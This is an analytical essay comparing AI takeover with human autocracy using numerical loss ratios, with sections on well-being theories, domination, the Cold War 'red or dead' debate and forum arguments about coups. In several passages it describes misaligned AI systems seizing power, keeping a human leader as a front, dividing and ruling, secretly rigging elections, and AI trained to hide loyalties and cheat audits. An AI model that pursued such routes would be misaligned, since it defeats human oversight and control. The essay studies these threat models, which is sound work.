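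A patriotic ruler might want his country to prosper but be indifferent to the rest of the world. Suppose he shares life-extending medicine only with his own nation. Compared with the 1,400-year lives of the good outcome, his compatriots would again lose the equivalent of 140 years each, and foreigners would lose 1,360. With an American ruler, the average loss worldwide would be about 1,310 years, so an AI takeover that killed everyone would be only 1.07 times as bad. It would be about 1.2 times as bad as rule by a Chinese autocrat, and 10 times as bad as rule by one who shared the medicine with everyone.

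## Is a comfortable life without power a serious loss?

The estimate that people would each lose 140 years under an autocrat who shares his medicine depends on a guess that living without power makes life a tenth worse. If the figure is a hundredth, each person loses 14 years, and an AI takeover that kills everyone is 100 times as bad as the autocracy. If it is a half, each person loses 700 years, and the takeover is only twice as bad. Nobody has measured the figure, and people will disagree about it because they disagree about what makes a life good.

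In the mildest version of a takeover, everyone alive survives, stays healthy for centuries and has more money than they can spend. They choose their own friends, work and hobbies, but they will never have any say over the laws, the armed forces or anything beyond Earth. Their ruler could be a person or an AI system.

### What makes a life good

Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a life goes. Desire theorists think it goes well when the person gets what she wants. Other philosophers think some things, such as friendship, knowledge, autonomy and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

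A hedonist should see little loss. People with no illness and no bills to pay might enjoy their lives as much as anyone does in the good outcome. Boredom, humiliation or fear that the ruler will change his mind could make them unhappy, but he could prevent much of this by deceiving them. Suppose he lets parties campaign and people vote, while his AI systems secretly fix the results. If nobody ever finds out, a hedonist must conclude that the voters have lost nothing.

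If a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, as desire theories hold, the loss depends on how much people want power and what they want it for. A voter in a country of 100 million has almost no influence on who governs, and many people don't bother to vote. Most people care more about their families, friends and work, all of which they would keep. But a Scot who wants an independent Scotland would never get it, and a grandmother who wants her grandchildren to live as free citizens would never see that happen.

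People might also stop wanting a say after a few decades of comfort, and the ruler could speed this up with propaganda or drugs. If only their final desires count, he makes them better off by teaching them to want less. Many desire theorists avoid this conclusion by counting what a person would want if she knew the facts and nobody had manipulated her. On that version, the Scot still suffers a loss even after she has forgotten that she ever wanted a say.

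The loss is largest on the view that autonomy and achievement are good in themselves, though it is smaller than it first looks. An AI system able to run the world could also prove theorems better than any mathematician, which might make a mathematician's life's work seem pointless. But the same would be true in a good outcome with equally capable AI, so the ruler doesn't cause that loss. The ruler does take away people's share in collective decisions and any achievement that needs power, such as founding a country or ending an injustice, but leaves them free to decide whom to marry and where to live. A political campaigner might lose most of what made her life worthwhile, while a gardener might lose very little. An average loss of a tenth of a life's value seems reasonable on this view, but 2% or 30% would be about as easy to defend.

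### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a tank in which scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You can choose a lifetime of wonderful experiences in advance, and once inside you won't know that they are fake. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had, and because someone floating in a tank isn't brave, kind or any other sort of person.

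If Nozick is right that people can lose something without ever feeling the loss, then rigged elections harm voters who never learn of the fraud, but that doesn't show the harm is large. In a comfortable life without power, people still have real friends and write real novels, and they lack only control over public affairs. A closer test than Nozick's experience machine would be a machine that faked only the election results. Many people who would refuse the experience machine with horror might not mind that one very much.

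People may also refuse the tank partly out of attachment to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them little about their real lives outside, about half chose to stay. Such attachment would make losing power hurt more for people who remember having it than for their descendants, so the present-people measure counts the people who would mind most.

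### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a person can be comfortable and well treated but still unfree. He is a republican in the old sense, meaning he thinks free people have no masters. In his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the powerful party doesn't have to consider the interests or opinions of the person affected. So a kind master who never gives his slave an order still dominates him, but a government doesn't dominate a taxpayer who can effectively challenge the tax.

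Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. He starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that computers might, if we were lucky, keep us as pets. Even a pet that is free to roam the house is under its owner's power. Sparrow thinks it would not be enough for the AI to ask us what we wanted and then do it. Citizens can ultimately keep a government in check because they could overthrow it, and people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one.

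Sparrow takes the same view of an AI guaranteed never to want to hurt us, though he admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits. It could hurt us if it wanted to, so it would still be our master. Only an AI unable to act against our interests would leave us free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and adds that fixing its motives in place would make any mistake in its idea of our interests more dangerous.

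Many good outcomes also fail by this standard. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that superintelligence will govern any future in which humanity persists, whether AI systems seized power or people succeeded in aligning them. If so, AI dominates people in both futures, and domination is no reason to prefer one to the other. It is a reason only if people in the good outcome can still overrule their AI systems.

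Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. Religious belief lends this some support, since many people believe in a God who could interfere in their lives at any moment and whom nobody could resist, and few of them regard this as a disaster. But they also believe that God is perfectly good, and nobody has much reason to believe that about a dictator or an AI system that seized power.

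On Pettit's definition, people at a master's mercy are unfree, but this lowers the present-people score only if it also makes their lives worse. Sparrow thinks it would, because people would flatter the AI to stay in its favour, as dogs do with their owners, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react. Pettit's sign of a free society is that people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, and Sparrow doubts that anyone would find much reassurance in looking into an AI's security cameras.

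The risk that the master will turn on people should matter even to a hedonist. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that he decides to kill everyone. Someone with 40 years left would face a risk of about 4%, which she might accept. But if people would otherwise live for 1,400 years on average, the same yearly risk cuts their life expectancy to about 580. That loss of about 820 years is far larger than the 140 years counted for powerlessness itself, so the longer people live, the more they need protection besides the master's kindness.

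### A human master or a machine

Domination in Pettit's sense requires a will, so a person or an AI system can dominate you, but a storm that wrecks your house doesn't. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares life under superintelligence to life under the laws of physics, which govern everything we do without coercing anyone. The comparison might fit an AI that enforced a fixed set of rules and had no further plans for us. It doesn't fit an autocrat, who can grant or refuse requests as he pleases. It also doesn't fit most AI takeovers, because the systems would have seized power to pursue their own goals.

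Even people who live comfortably may care whether a human or an AI rules them. Those who value equality will resent an autocrat more, because he has no better claim to rule than his subjects do. Those who value humanity's independence will resent AI more, because only AI rule brings what Bales calls disenfranchisement.

The ruler's behavior would probably matter more than either feeling, and an autocrat could be more tiresome to live under than an AI system. He might want admiration and expect his subjects to attend parades. An AI system that kept people alive out of slight goodwill might not care what they thought of it.

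### Disempowerment as the default

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that something like the comfortable life without power is a likely result if companies soon build AI that can develop new technology without human help. (The "baseline" in the title is the default to expect, and has nothing to do with the good outcome from which the loss ratio is calculated.)

Factory-farmed animals suffer because people extract something from them. Like Herd's ruler with robots, a superintelligence with mature technology would not need human labour, so it would not have this reason to make people suffer. The essay's argument, like Greenblatt's, relies on the AI having slight goodwill towards people. Most people would feel that much goodwill towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if they could preserve it safely and with very few resources. AI systems might acquire such goodwill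 from training on human writing, or from a partly successful attempt at alignment.

The loss would be matter and energy. About four billion galaxies are within reach, and humanity would get a tiny fraction of them. The table shows what different fractions would amount to for the eight billion people alive today, assuming 100 billion stars in each galaxy.

| What people keep | Stars per person | Share of the reachable stars |
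|---|---|---|
| The sun | one eight-billionth | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| The Milky Way | about 12 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One galaxy in every thousand | about 50 million | 0.1% |

Even the smallest share, an eight-billionth of the sun's output, is more than 2,000 times as much power as the whole world now uses. Someone who lived on it for 1,400 years might do almost as well as in the good outcome, so this future could score high on the present-people measure. On the cosmic measure, what people do with the sun or even the Milky Way adds almost nothing, and the score depends on how the AI systems use the rest. The score is near zero if they create nothing of value. If Greenblatt's guess is right, it is 10–30% of what people would have achieved if they had stayed in control.

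The high score for present people depends on the assumption that nobody has much use for more than her share, and the essay gives reasons to doubt this. The amount of computing anyone can do depends on how much matter they have, so people with only a small share could never become as powerful as the strongest AI systems. A small store of resources would also limit how long anyone could live after the stars have burned out. Someone who hopes to live for a trillion years, or to become a superintelligence herself, would lose a great deal.

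One reader of the essay called the arrangement very fragile, arguing that AI systems would let people die out if they valued them slightly less and would share power if they valued them slightly more. That seems to understate the range of possibilities, because people could be rich but powerless with anything from one star to millions of galaxies.

A more serious problem for people alive today is that a superintelligence's goodwill might be towards humanity in general rather than towards them. In a reply to another reader, the essay's author concedes that a stingy superintelligence could use up the Earth first and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Everyone now alive would die, although humanity would still have a comfortable future. So a prediction that humanity will survive in comfort doesn't tell us how present people would fare.

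Whether to hurry also depends on the measure. The essay argues for a long pause. If AI systems would give people their sliver within ten years, humanity might get far more by waiting, perhaps for as little as 1,000 years, until it could build superintelligence safely. But everyone alive today would be dead by then, after living about 40 more years on average. By contrast, 1,400 years of comfort without power would be worth 1,260 good years if powerlessness made each year a tenth less valuable, and the average would still be 630 if the takeover killed half of all people. The author has little patience with this reasoning and points out that people who badly wanted more life could sign up for cryonics, which freezes the dead in the hope that future technology will revive them. Few do, though one reader said he had refused because he doubted that the person revived would be him.

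### Better red than dead

The nearest precedent for weighing survival against freedom is the Cold War argument over whether it was better to be "red than dead". Bertrand Russell thought that if the Soviet Union would not agree to disarm, the West should give up its nuclear weapons anyway, even at the risk of Communist rule. Sidney Hook, an anti-Communist American philosopher, attacked this view in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Russell replied twice that year, according to *A Concise Bertrand Russell Bibliography*, and Hook reprinted both replies in his own book.

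Russell (1961) argued again in *Has Man a Future?* that dying for a cause is noble if your death promotes it, but that a nuclear war could not promote liberty. It might leave nobody alive, or a few bands of plunderers, or at best a harsh dictatorship that rationed everything. Even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies claimed, later generations could improve it, as people had in time reformed or swept away past tyrannies, but nobody could improve a world of corpses. He also denied that people who disliked Communism had any right to kill millions of Indians and Africans who wanted no part in the quarrel. Worldview's *To the Summit—Reluctantly* reports that Hannah Arendt had made a similar point. She thought a man can choose between liberty and death for himself, but not for the human race.

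Hook (1962) thought it absurd to claim that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror was keeping the peace and might continue to until both sides disarmed under controls. He warned that the West could surrender and end up both red and dead. If people would accept any terms to survive, he added, it was fair to ask why others had been expected to die fighting Hitler. He also doubted that the conquered could free themselves later, because a Communist government with the world's only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered resistance fighters. He argued that the people who had called for disarmament would then have the same reasons to call for handing the fighters over.

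In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka treated the dispute as a choice under uncertainty. Keeping nuclear weapons risked nuclear war, while giving them up risked a lesser but more likely disaster, domination by the rival superpower. He thought that nobody knew the probabilities or the harms well enough to calculate expected losses, and that simply avoiding the worst possible outcome was not a plausible rule either. His *disaster avoidance principle* is to choose the option least likely to lead to any disaster, which in this case meant keeping the weapons.

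For example, suppose that disarming brings a 40% chance of domination and keeping the weapons brings a 10% chance of war. Kavka's principle favours keeping them whether war is twice or eight times as bad as domination. Someone who trusted the numbers enough to calculate expected losses would disarm if war were more than four times as bad.

The principle is plausible only if both outcomes are disasters of roughly the same size. On the cosmic measure, a ruler who kept everyone comfortable on Earth forever would be about as bad as extinction, so a minister could sensibly choose the policy that made either outcome least likely. On the present-people measure, his rule might hardly be a disaster, and the minister would have little reason to risk mass death to avoid it.

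The Cold War case differs from the comfortable life because being red could mean censorship, prison camps and secret police. Some of Hook's argument is about that cruelty, and he compares the Soviet camps to the Nazi ones. That part has less force against a ruler who treats everyone well.

A bigger difference is that Soviet rule ended in 1991, 33 years after the exchange in *The New Leader*, without a nuclear war. Hook had noticed one weakness that made this possible. The Communists could not be sure of the loyalty of their own people, still less of the nations they held captive. A ruler with obedient AI would not have this weakness, and neither would AI systems ruling for themselves.

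Russell's argument depends on tyranny being temporary. A tyranny lasts 250 years on average if each 25-year generation has a one in ten chance of overthrowing it, and that is a quarter of a millionth of a billion-year future. If the chance is zero, it lasts the whole billion years. The difference matters much less to people with 40 years left, who would have only about a 15% chance of living to see the tyranny end even in the first case. Someone who counts the long-run future can therefore agree with Russell about the Soviet Union and still think he would be wrong about a tyranny secured by AI.

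## Why the two measures give different ratios

Two ministers can agree on everything that would happen in both takeovers and still calculate loss ratios on opposite sides of 1, if one counts the long-run future and the other counts only people alive at the time.

### Writing down the losses

On the cosmic measure, let f be the value that a future achieves as a fraction of what the good outcome would achieve. The loss is then

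1 − f.

In the earlier formula for the loss ratio, every future, including the good outcome, was scored against the best attainable one. Switching to f, which divides each score by the good outcome's score, leaves the ratio unchanged. Suppose the good outcome scores 0.5, AI takeover 0.1 and autocracy 0.3. The losses from takeover and autocracy are then 0.4 and 0.2 under the earlier formula. With f, takeover scores 0.2 and autocracy 0.6, so the losses are 0.8 and 0.4. The ratio is 2 in both cases.

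On the present-people measure, let s be the share of people alive at the takeover who survive it. Let q be how good the survivors' remaining lives are compared with the lives they would have had in the good outcome, counting both length and quality. Someone who lives half as long in equal comfort has a q of 0.5. The loss is

1 − s × q.

The dead score 0. If the survivors' lives are worse than death, q is negative and the loss is greater than 1.

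The loss ratio, R, is the loss from AI takeover divided by the loss from autocracy. The cosmic ratio depends only on f, and the present-people ratio only on s and q. A ruler could do well on f and terribly on s and q, or the reverse.

### Two autocrats

The numbers in this example are illustrative. For the AI takeover, f is 0.2, the middle of Greenblatt's 10–30% range. Half of all people survive, which matches the estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The survivors' lives are half as good as in the good outcome, which is simply an assumption.

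One autocrat is kind but leaves almost all the stars empty, so his f is 0.1. Hardly anyone dies when he takes power and he shares his life-extending medicine, so his s is 0.99. His subjects lose only a tenth of the value of their lives by living without power, so his q is 0.9.

The other autocrat kills a fifth of humanity (s = 0.8), roughly the share of Cambodians who died under the Khmer Rouge, and treats the survivors brutally (q = 0.25). He later reforms, and the civilisation he builds across the galaxies is nearly as good as the one free people would have built (f = 0.9).

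That q is about right for a ruler who reforms if he keeps the medicine to himself until then. If he shared it from the start, q would be higher, because a bad half-century is a small part of a 1,400-year life. Suppose he withholds it for 51 years, life in those years is worth nothing, and one person in 40 dies each year. Only 28% of the survivors are still alive when he reforms. If their lives from then on are nine-tenths as good as in the good outcome, the average q is 0.28 × 0.9, or about 0.25.

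| Outcome | Cosmic loss | Cosmic ratio | Present-people loss | Present-people ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 0.80 | | 0.75 | |
| Kind autocrat who wastes space | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.109 | 6.9 |
| Harsh autocrat who reforms | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

AI takeover is about equally bad on both measures, so the reversals come entirely from how outcomes under the autocrats differ between the measures. Under the kind autocrat, living people keep 89% of what they would have had in the good outcome, but the long-run future keeps only 10%. AI takeover is therefore nearly seven times as bad as his rule for people alive today, and slightly less bad for the long run. Under the autocrat who reforms, the long-run future keeps 90%, but living people keep only 20% because most of them die before he becomes a good ruler.

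The ministers would disagree less about other autocrats. If f were 0.6, s 0.95 and q 0.9, the ratio would be 2 on the cosmic measure and 5.2 on the present-people measure. Both ministers would then think AI takeover worse and disagree only about how much worse.

There is dispute over which of the two f values is higher. Davidson tentatively thinks an AI takeover would be less bad, which fits the kind autocrat's cosmic ratio better than the reformed autocrat's.

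The ratio is most sensitive to the autocrat's loss when that loss is small, so a very high ratio mostly reflects confidence that the autocrat would be good. If the kind autocrat's subjects lost a twentieth of the value of their lives instead of a tenth, the present-people ratio would rise from 6.9 to 12.6. Halving the reformed autocrat's cosmic loss would double the cosmic ratio to 16. By contrast, if the AI systems created nothing of value, the cosmic ratio for the reformed autocrat would rise only from 8 to 10.

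Nobody will know in advance which kind of autocrat they would get. If the two were equally likely, the expected loss from autocracy would be 0.5 on the cosmic measure and about 0.45 on the present-people measure. AI takeover would then be about 1.6 times as bad as autocracy on both, so in this case not knowing the ruler's character removes nearly all of the disagreement. (Averaging the ratios instead of the losses would give about 4 on either measure, which is wrong, because the decision depends on expected losses.)

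### How likely an AI takeover has to be

Suppose a minister can accept an autocracy that would end all risk of AI takeover. If she refuses, there is a probability p of AI takeover, and otherwise the good outcome follows. Accepting brings the loss from autocracy for certain, while refusing brings p times the loss from AI takeover. Accepting therefore has the lower expected loss when

p × (loss from AI takeover) > (loss from autocracy),

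which is the same as p > 1 ÷ R. The *break-even probability* is 1 ÷ R.

With the kind autocrat, the minister who counts living people has a ratio of 6.9 and should accept if the chance of AI takeover is above 14.5%. The minister who counts the long-run future has a ratio of 0.89, which gives a break-even probability of 112%, so she should refuse even if AI takeover is certain. With the autocrat who reforms, the minister who counts the long-run future should accept if the chance is above 12.5%, and the one who counts living people should never accept.

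Real choices are seldom this stark. The merger of AI companies would change both probabilities by a few points, and R is the largest increase in the chance of autocracy worth accepting for each point cut from the chance of AI takeover. Suppose the merger cut the chance of takeover by two percentage points, raised the chance of autocracy by five, and lowered the chance of the good outcome by three. It would then reduce expected loss only if R were above 2.5. If the autocrat would be kind, the minister who counts living people would vote for the merger and the other would vote against it.

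### "A tenth as bad"

In a 2025 LessWrong post introducing the report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson wrote that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, there would be a strong case for working to prevent coups, because so few people were doing so.

A commenter objected to the logic, arguing that if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and ended the race that creates most of the risk of AI takeover, it might be the best thing that could happen. The commenter took "a tenth as bad" to mean losing 10% of the value of the future instead of nearly all of it. On that reading, making a human takeover more likely is good for anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10%, the break-even probability for a ratio of 10. The commenter thought most people who had studied the question put the chance higher than that.

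The commenter noted one condition, that a human takeover must be equally likely to replace an AI takeover and a future in which nobody seizes power. Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report, didn't think it held. He agreed that AI takeover would be much less likely once a coup had succeeded, partly because the coup would end the race within that country. But he thought successful coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody would have seized power. Someone staging a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power for him, and can't easily use people to control them, because most people oppose him. If the systems then hand power to him instead of keeping it, they were probably aligned, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

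Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Count the loss from AI takeover as 100 and the loss from autocracy as 10. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems are misaligned and would take over if nobody staged a coup. On the commenter's reasoning, a coup replaces an expected loss of 30 with a certain loss of 10. Now suppose that misaligned systems ordered to carry out a coup give the leader lasting power only one time in ten, and otherwise keep it, while aligned systems always obey. Out of 100 attempted coups, 27 end in AI takeover, 3 produce an autocracy in place of an AI takeover, and 70 produce an autocracy in place of the good outcome. The average loss is

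0.27 × 100 + 0.73 × 10 = 34.3,

which is worse than no coup at all. Of the 73 autocracies, only 3 prevented an AI takeover. That is about 4%, well short of the 10% needed to break even. For the coup to reduce the expected loss, misaligned systems would have to hand over power for good more than about a quarter of the time. They might do so if the coup came early, when they were too weak to seize power themselves.

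Another participant thought that a successful coup was much weaker evidence of alignment than this. Misaligned AI systems might take over the United States through a human leader because it was convenient, then keep using him while they gathered more power. Finnveden replied that this partly depends on definitions. Suppose the systems are sure to end up in control. If the result is called an AI takeover, his argument still holds. If it is called a human takeover, an AI takeover is still likely to follow. This report calls it an AI takeover. Under either definition, fewer coups would produce a lasting autocracy.

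The same participant saw stronger evidence pointing the other way. Almost nobody wants a coup, and practical measures such as audits of AI systems and better security against tampering can make one harder. Some of these measures also protect against misaligned AI. A world in which someone could stage a coup in the United States had probably neglected them, so its AI systems were more likely to be misaligned from the start. If the chance of misalignment in the example were 60% instead of 30%, the expected loss would be 60 without a coup and 58.6 with one, making the coup slightly better. Finnveden's argument makes a coup look much worse than the simple 10% rule suggests, but it doesn't show that a coup always raises the expected loss.

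The two also disagreed about whether a coup in one country would end the race between countries. Finnveden thought that AI able to stage a coup would already be very capable, and that a country with a big lead could soon use it to end the international race too. He conceded that the argument fails if the race is close. Without such a lead, the new ruler might keep taking risks with AI to stay ahead of foreign rivals. If r is the chance that AI systems later take power from him, the break-even probability becomes

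r + (1 − r) ÷ R.

With a ratio of 10 and a one in ten chance of losing power this way, it rises from 10% to 19%.

A reply defending the original claim said the claim had assumed that work against coups would leave the risk of AI takeover unchanged. The reply argued that this work would usually lower that risk, because a leader plotting a coup would have reason to train AI systems to hide their loyalties and cheat on audits, and to follow an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. Misaligned systems could also divide and rule, gaining influence by offering ambitious people more power, much as the Conquistadors did.

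Davidson's point about neglect holds for measures that block both kinds of takeover. A participant in a later forum discussion guessed that ten to a hundred times as much money and labour goes into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of power, at least among people in the effective altruism and AI safety movements. Suppose the two risks are equally likely, and the good done by an extra hour of work on a risk is inversely proportional to the hours people already spend on it. If autocracy is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, an hour spent preventing autocracy does as much good as an hour spent preventing AI takeover when AI takeover gets ten times the effort, and ten times as much good when it gets a hundred times the effort. But if coups were the best protection against AI takeover, preventing them would do harm however few people worked on it.

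### When refusing brings an autocrat anyway

The break-even calculation also assumes that avoiding AI takeover leads to the good outcome. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people would control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and the ranges around it are wide. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an existing autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or that the leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, since a company would have to get past its own government.

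Let c be the chance of autocracy if no AI takeover happens. If the autocrat who might come to power later is no better or worse than the one on offer, the break-even probability becomes

(1 − c) ÷ (R − c).

When c is 23%, the minister's threshold for accepting autocracy falls from 12.5% to 9.9% at a ratio of 8, and from 14.5% to 11.6% at a ratio of 6.9. The threshold is lower because refusing is less likely to lead to the good outcome. If the ratio is below 1, she should still refuse.

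The effect is much larger if the two autocrats differ. Suppose the kind one is on offer and refusing him creates a 23% chance of the harsh one. On the present-people measure, accepting means a loss of 0.109, while refusing means an expected loss of at least 0.23 × 0.8, or 0.184, even with no risk of AI takeover. The minister who counts living people should therefore accept immediately. If instead the autocrat on offer will reform and the likely alternative would waste space, the minister who counts the long-run future should accept immediately. But any would-be ruler can claim that he is the kind one and that someone worse is coming, and nobody can check.

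### Why the baseline matters

All these ratios measure losses from the good outcome. Many people would more naturally compare a takeover with life as it is now, and on the present-people measure that changes the results completely. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, and would have 1,400 in the good outcome. If AI systems seized power but shared life-extending medicine with the survivors, a person's expected future would be worth

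0.5 × 0.5 × 1,400 = 350 good years,

which is far more than 40. The table does the same for the other outcomes, assuming that a year in the good outcome is as good as a year now.

| Outcome | Good years expected per person | Change from today's 40 | Loss from the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 1,400 | +1,360 | 0 |
| Kind autocrat | 1,247 | +1,207 | 153 |
| AI takeover | 350 | +310 | 1,050 |
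| Harsh autocrat who reforms | 280 | +240 | 1,120 |

Compared with today, the average person gains from an AI takeover that kills half of humanity and from either autocracy, so there is no loss ratio. Dividing the gains gives 310 ÷ 1,207, or about 0.26. This means the gain from AI takeover is about a quarter as large as the gain from rule by the kind autocrat, and it should not be read as AI takeover being a quarter as bad.

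If nobody shared the medicine, the two baselines would give very different ratios. Survivors of the AI takeover would live out their remaining 40 years at half quality. Including those who died, the average person would expect 10 good years, compared with about 36 under the kind autocrat. Measured against the 40 years people can expect today, the losses are 30 and 4.4 years, so AI takeover is 6.9 times as bad. Measured against the 1,400 years of the good outcome, the losses are 1,390 and 1,364 years, and the ratio is 1.02. The two baselines give the same answer if medicine advances without superintelligence. Bostrom models a case in which the yearly risk of death falls to one in 1,400 before anyone deploys superintelligence, so people would have 1,400 years to lose under either baseline.

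The result also depends on how much people discount future years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an AI takeover that shares the medicine is better for the average person than life today only if s × q is above 56%. The takeover in the example, at 25%, therefore becomes a loss, while the kind autocracy, at 89%, is still a gain.

The same problem can arise on the cosmic measure, where "life as it is now" would have to mean a future without superintelligence. If such a future had a hundredth of the value of the good outcome, which is roughly Soares's guess, an AI takeover with an f of 0.2 would be better. Soares would not draw that conclusion, because he expects AI takeover to score close to 0.

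To find the break-even probability, a minister has to use as her baseline what would happen if neither takeover occurred. If rivals are racing to build superintelligence and one of them will probably succeed, the baseline is something like the good outcome. If a worldwide ban would really hold, the baseline is roughly the life people have now. In the ban case, the present-people measure implies that she should prefer the kind autocrat to the ban even with no risk of AI takeover, and that she should prefer the AI takeover to the ban too. Bostrom's suggestion that people might tolerate even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence relies on the same comparison with a life that ends in a few decades. Most people would recoil from this, and might reasonably doubt as a result that expected years of life are the right thing to add up.

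### Whether the death toll should change anyone's mind

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says that on typical worldviews it probably shouldn't change your actions much whether you expect an AI takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people, or whether human extinction is 10% or 90% likely. His reason is that even if people survived, they would have lost power, and the future would probably be much less good because AI systems would use the universe's resources worse. Levin, whose own estimate is 89%, agrees.

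With a population of eight billion, the difference between 25% and 90% of people dying is 5.2 billion deaths. The cosmic measure, 1 − f, doesn't include these deaths, so the AI takeover in the example has a loss of 0.8 whichever figure is right. On the present-people measure, the loss is 0.625 if 25% die and 0.95 if 90% die, assuming that survivors' lives are half as good as in the good outcome.

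| Loss ratio | 25% of people die | 90% of people die |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic, kind autocrat | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Cosmic, harsh autocrat who reforms | 8 | 8 |
| Present-people, kind autocrat | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Present-people, harsh autocrat who reforms | 0.78 | 1.19 |

Someone who counts living people and expects a 15% chance of AI takeover should refuse the kind autocrat if a takeover would kill 25% of people, because the break-even probability is 17%. If it would kill 90%, the break-even probability falls to 11% and she should accept. The death toll matters more if survivors would live well. If their lives were nine-tenths as good as in the good outcome, the break-even probability would be 34% with the lower death toll and 12% with the higher one. The higher death toll also changes the harsh autocrat from never worth accepting to worth accepting when AI takeover is more than 84% likely.

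The death toll can also affect how fast to build superintelligence. At a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's 44% threshold would allow a launch expected to kill 25% of people but rule out one expected to kill 90%.

Greenblatt's remark holds more widely for people deciding whether to work on preventing AI takeover at all. Killing a quarter of humanity would be the worst disaster in history, so a researcher who would work to prevent the deaths of 90% of people would probably also work to prevent the deaths of 25%. Similarly, one commenter on an earlier discussion thought it mattered whether the chance that literally everyone dies was 10%, 50% or 90%. But the answer made little difference to their own priorities, since a world where AI systems care little about people looks bad for people anyway. Choosing between AI takeover and autocracy is harder, because a lower death toll on one side can change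 which is worse.

Even on the cosmic measure, the death toll could matter a little as evidence. AI systems that spared most people might share some human values, and so might use the stars better. But Greenblatt expects people to survive mostly because sparing them would take less than a billionth of the available resources, so their survival would be almost no evidence of how the systems would use the rest.

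### Counting misery in later generations

People who accept the asymmetry can't use the present-people measure as it stands, because they also have to count miserable people born later. Suppose each miserable life counts as much as one early death, and leave aside the miserable people whom even the good outcome would contain. If D is the number of miserable lives that a takeover leads to later, in billions, the loss becomes

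1 − s × q + D ÷ 8.

Under the kind autocrat, the population stays near eight billion and people live for 1,400 years, so about 5.7 million are born each year. If he makes all of them happy, D is 0 and the ratio stays at 6.9. If one in a hundred instead has a life worse than nothing, perhaps because she belongs to a sect he dislikes, there are 5.7 billion such lives after 100,000 years. His loss grows from 0.109 to 0.82, and the ratio falls to 0.91. After a million years the ratio is 0.10, which means AI takeover is about a tenth as bad as his rule.

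The harsh autocrat does nearly all his damage in his first 51 years, when he withholds the medicine. His 6.4 billion surviving subjects live for about 80 years and have 80 million children a year, so 4.1 billion children are born before he reforms. If one in ten of those children has a life worse than nothing, D is 0.41 and his loss rises only from 0.80 to 0.85. The ratio falls from 0.94 to 0.88 and stays there however long he rules. After 100,000 years, the autocrat who killed 1.6 billion people and the one who killed hardly anyone look about equally bad.

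Even if the present-people measure also counts later victims, it gives a different ratio from the cosmic measure. On the cosmic measure, AI takeover is eight times as bad as rule by the autocrat who reforms, because he eventually makes a vast number of good lives possible. Someone who accepts the asymmetry gives him no credit for those lives, and still thinks his rule is slightly worse than AI takeover.

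All this assumes that the AI systems create no miserable beings. If they made eight billion conscious machines that suffered, and each counted as much as a person, the loss from AI takeover would rise from 0.75 to 1.75. AI takeover would then be about twice as bad as either autocracy after 100,000 years. A civilisation that could run minds on the power of whole stars could make far more than eight billion. Someone who accepts the asymmetry would therefore have to judge how likely such machines are before deciding which takeover to fear more.

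## Which measure policy arguments use

People who argue about AI policy seldom say whether they are counting the long-run future or the people alive today. Their wording often gives it away, though, and four questions help to find out:

- Whose interests does the argument count? They could be those of one country's citizens, everyone now alive, or everyone who will ever live.
- Over what period? A few years of damage, a lifetime and a billion years give very different totals.
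- Against what baseline? The alternative could be the good outcome, life as it is now, or a rival's victory.
- What loss ratio does the conclusion need? A policy that trades one risk for the other needs a ratio above the rise in the chance of autocracy divided by the cut in the chance of AI takeover. If it lowers both chances, or raises both, the ratio doesn't matter.

Calculating the ratio is useful even if an author answers no other question. The examples of the kind autocrat and the harsh one who reforms gave ratios between 0.89 and 8 across the two measures. If a policy needs only a ratio above 0.5, both ministers can support it in all of those cases without settling their disagreement.

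### Losing the race to an autocracy

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that safety work needs time to catch up because AI systems now help to build their successors. But he thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead, which would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

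In part of his essay, Amodei clearly counts living people. He hopes AI will cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay of a few years would matter very little to someone who counted only the long-run future. The slowdown he has in mind is also short, perhaps "an extra year or two".

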